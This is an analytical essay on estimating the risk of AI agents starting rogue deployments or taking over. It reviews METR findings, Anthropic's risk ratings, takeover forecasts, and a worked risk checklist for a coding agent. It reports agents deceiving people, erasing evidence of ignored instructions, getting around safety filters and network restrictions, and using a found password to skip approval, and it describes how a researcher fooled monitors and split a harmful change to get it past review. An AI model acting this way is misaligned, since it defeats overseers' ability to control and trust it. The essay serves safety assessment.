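To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests, and rated how far each agent had gone beyond its limits and how much it had tried to conceal. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Futurism (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken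 egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on whether they are realistic.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but was uneven. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors didn't read the notes in which the researcher planned this, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. Because the leading models couldn't do long chains of reasoning without writing them out, METR concluded that it would be very hard for these models to disable or fool the monitors.

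METR concluded that agents inside the companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Planning therefore has a different weight in each part. The agents could already plan well enough to start something small. The abilities they lacked for something lasting were mainly strategic judgement and stealth, which are close to what a long plan against opposition requires. The July attack on Hugging Face is consistent with both parts, since the agents organised themselves on a large scale while OpenAI wasn't looking for them.

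METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring" (quoted in Futurism). It also thinks that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing each model at its public release. This seems right for this danger, because a model can work inside a company for months before customers get it, often with more access than customers would grant it.

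### How developers rate their own models

Anthropic publishes an assessment with every model and a broader risk report periodically. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) describes the main threat from misalignment as involving a system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and hide this from oversight. Such a system could plausibly take actions that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

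Anthropic considers this threat applicable to Opus 5 and some earlier models, so its risk estimate does not assume that Opus 5 can't plan. Anthropic rated the risk very low because the model showed no new worrying tendencies and its ability to act covertly did not reduce confidence in the assessment.

Part of the evidence came from monitoring inside the company, where Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to use a service it had no right to. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, always to complete a user's task and not for some independent goal. The finding is more reassuring about power-seeking that needs a long-horizon plan than about power-seeking that takes only a few steps, because a million responses a day could still include up to 100 such attempts.

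The ratings changed over the summer:

| Model | Date of the assessment | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Very low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk "low", which is worse than the rating for Opus 5. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had disclosed its own three break-ins six days after it published the assessment of Opus 5. The rating stayed at "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model did better than any earlier model on the company's main alignment test. Opus 5.5 therefore got a worse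 rating than Opus 5 despite a better score, which makes sense if the incidents had shown that the scores were less informative than people thought.

Verbal ratings are hard to use in a calculation. A move from "very low" to "low" is a tenfold increase in risk if the terms mean 0.1% and 1%, but a small one if they mean 0.5% and 0.7%. Anthropic's earlier rating for Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". The fuller wording for Opus 5, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5*, at least ranks the risk against that of earlier models, describing it as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

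Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the reasoning behind the September ratings. It makes eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. If severe misalignment of this kind did exist unnoticed, Anthropic considers it only somewhat likely that the safeguards would work. The first limitation the report lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

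An argument of this kind is close to a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The approach comes from older safety-critical industries. Context matters a lot for agents. A company that has argued convincingly that an agent is safe for answering customers' questions needs a new argument before it lets the same agent issue refunds.

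After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In July, OpenAI argued that tests of models that work for long periods should match the length of runs in real use. It also said that overseers should check what a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. A monitor that judges single actions could miss a plan made entirely of permitted steps.

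Outsiders can check these arguments only as far as the developer lets them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August argument on behalf of METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning but can't establish whether the underlying facts are correct.

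### When "it cannot plan well enough" stops working

An assessor who wants to show that a system is safe may be tempted by a short argument:

1. Serious harm would need a long, covert plan.
2. This system can't carry one out.
3. Therefore the risk of serious harm is low.

Most planning tests concern step 2, but the risk estimate depends just as much on step 1. In the hypothetical calculation, perfect evidence for step 2 makes the risk zero if step 1 is true, but leaves a risk of 1% if step 1 is false.

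Step 2 is also hard to establish and soon goes out of date. In one of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, Opus 5 had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign to design 30 proteins. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced none, and the model produced no output for its last eight hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic used this as evidence that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 and got stuck checking its own work. In thezvi's view, the test should measure what a smart user could get out of the model, and no smart user would let it sit idle for eight hours. The same objection applies to tests of planning for power, since a better harness or a few reminders might remove the weakness the argument depends on.

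If planning ability is not what limits the risk, the assessor needs other evidence, which can be gathered without a theory of the system's long-term goals. The assessor needs to know what the system can reach in a few steps, which staff can find out by listing its permissions, stored passwords and connections to other systems. The assessor also needs to know how often the system takes a harmful step when it is stuck, how reliably monitors catch these steps, and how long it takes to undo the damage.

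Estimating rates like these takes many trials. If a system has a 1% chance of doing harm in each independent trial, it has about a 5% chance of completing 298 trials without doing any. Roughly 300 trials without harm therefore support a rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each trial has to give the system a real opportunity to do harm, and trials that the system recognises as tests may provide no evidence.

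Several weak arguments also give less assurance together if one mistake could make them all wrong. Suppose an assessor thinks that the system probably can't plan covertly, probably has no motive, and would probably get caught, and gives each of these a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But all three may rest on tests. If there is a 5% chance that the system recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and this would make all three arguments wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is above 5%. Evidence of another kind, such as logs from real use or a password that the company has deleted, would help more than a fourth argument from the same tests.

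METR's finding that agents couldn't keep a large rogue deployment going is good evidence against a lasting takeover by the models of early 2026. An assessor shouldn't treat it as evidence against short-term harm, because those models might still be able to do plenty of damage in an afternoon.

### Forecasts and their conditions

Forecasts of an AI takeover run from negligible to even odds, but people are often forecasting different things.

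| Forecaster | What they expect | By when | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Leading agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment | About the end of February 2027 | None on ability, but whether they try depends on another jump in ambition and deceptiveness |
| Christiano | A chance of takeover something like a coin flip | No date for this figure | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
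| Christiano | A high risk of takeover, with no figure | Late 2029 | None, since he allows for realistic policy responses |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None |
| Carlsmith, low values | About 1% for the same outcome | 2070 | Low estimates for the premises |
| Kaplan | Dismisses existential risk from AI and gives no figure | None | None |

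Cotra's forecast, from late August 2026, is about the agents' ability. For a takeover to follow, the agents would have to want a lasting deployment, draw newer and more capable models into it, and undermine the company's monitoring. The company would have to keep handing work over to them, and governments and armed forces would have to come to depend on the same systems. She finds this plausible but didn't give a date for the takeover. These steps form a chain like Carlsmith's, except that success at one step makes the next easier.

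Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in control, and anyone trying to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks there is meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, though much of it comes later. He expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, which could soon lead to enormous numbers of agents more capable than the best people. He says he didn't base his figures on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events, and that someone else might say 10% or 90%.

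Christiano's 50% risk estimate is easy to misquote because it assumes that developers build AI as fast as they can. If there is a 20% chance that they do, and the risk is otherwise 10%, the overall risk is 18%. The 20% and 10% are invented for illustration, and Christiano's own overall figure may be higher, since he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

Sceptics seldom give numbers, but their views have conditions too. Barak and Edelman assume that people keep good short-term AI systems on their side and can rely on them. Rohin Shah's optimism depends on short training episodes producing short-term goals, and the Hugging Face incident is some evidence against this. Kaplan's dismissal has no condition that an event could test.

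I don't think an assessor should use any of these figures in a risk estimate for one deployed system, for the same reasons they shouldn't use Carlsmith's 5%. The figures are more useful for deciding how long an assessment stays valid. If Cotra is even roughly right about the pace, METR's finding about models from February and March 2026 is weak evidence about the models of early 2027.

### A checklist, applied to one coding agent

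Suppose a payments company wants a coding agent to maintain its software for a year. The agent works for up to six hours at a time, installs outside software and keeps notes that it can read in later runs. Staff approve its changes before they go live. All the figures below are invented.

1. Define the system, the harm and the period. The system here is the model together with its harness, notes and permissions. The company counts it as serious harm if money or records are lost and staff can't restore them within a day. The period is one year.

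2. List the harmful acts within a few steps. Staff discover a password in a settings file that lets anyone put changes live without approval. The agent could find it and use it in two steps.

3. Measure how often the agent takes them. In a copy of the company's systems, the assessor gives the agent 400 tasks that it can't finish by permitted means. It uses the password in six of them, or 1.5%. The company expects the agent to get stuck like this 2,000 times a year, which would mean about 30 uses. Staff judge that one use in 1,000 would do serious harm before anyone noticed, so this route carries a risk of about 3% a year.

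4. Test planning, using the best harness available and runs as long as the real ones. The assessor changes goals and obstacles partway through, and checks whether the agent gives up part of its score to leave something useful for a later run. It does this once in 200 trials, and the assessor can't tell whether that was a plan or an accident. She settles on a 5% chance of sustained covert planning and a 10% chance of serious harm if it happens.

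5. Look for the bottleneck. Giving the agent a written plan for using the password doesn't change how often it does so. Telling it that it may report a task as impossible cuts the rate by two-thirds. The agent wasn't short of a plan, so the company puts that sentence into its standard instructions.

6. Close the short routes and test again. The company deletes the password. In 400 new trials the agent does nothing comparable, but a clean record of that length is still compatible with a rate of about 0.75%. At that rate there would be 15 such acts a year and a risk of 1.5%. The assessor uses this figure and takes no credit for the new instruction until she has tested it separately.

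7. Test the people and the monitors. An engineer plays the agent for a week and gets a harmful change approved by splitting it into four harmless-looking ones. The company starts monitoring the agent's notes and has a second person review related changes together. Staff now judge that one act in 5,000 would do serious harm, which brings this route down to 0.3%.

8. Combine the routes and see which is larger. The assessor leaves the estimate for covert planning alone, because an agent that hides its plans might get around the new checks.

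| Stage | Planned route | Short route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first proposed | 0.5% | 2.85% | 3.4% |
| Password deleted | 0.5% | 1.43% | 1.9% |
| New monitoring and review | 0.5% | 0.29% | 0.8% |

At first, halving the chance of covert planning would have cut the 3.4% total by less than 0.2 percentage points. The planned route is now the larger source of risk, so the next improvement should target it. For example, the company could wipe the agent's notes every week, though the agent would then work more slowly. Whether a 0.8% risk is acceptable depends on how much the agent saves and how often the contractors who now do the job cause the same kind of harm.

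9. Decide in advance what will reopen the assessment. The company chooses a new model, a new harness, longer runs, any new permission, or the passing of three months. In the second month, a manager asks to let the agent issue refunds, and the assessor goes back to step 2.
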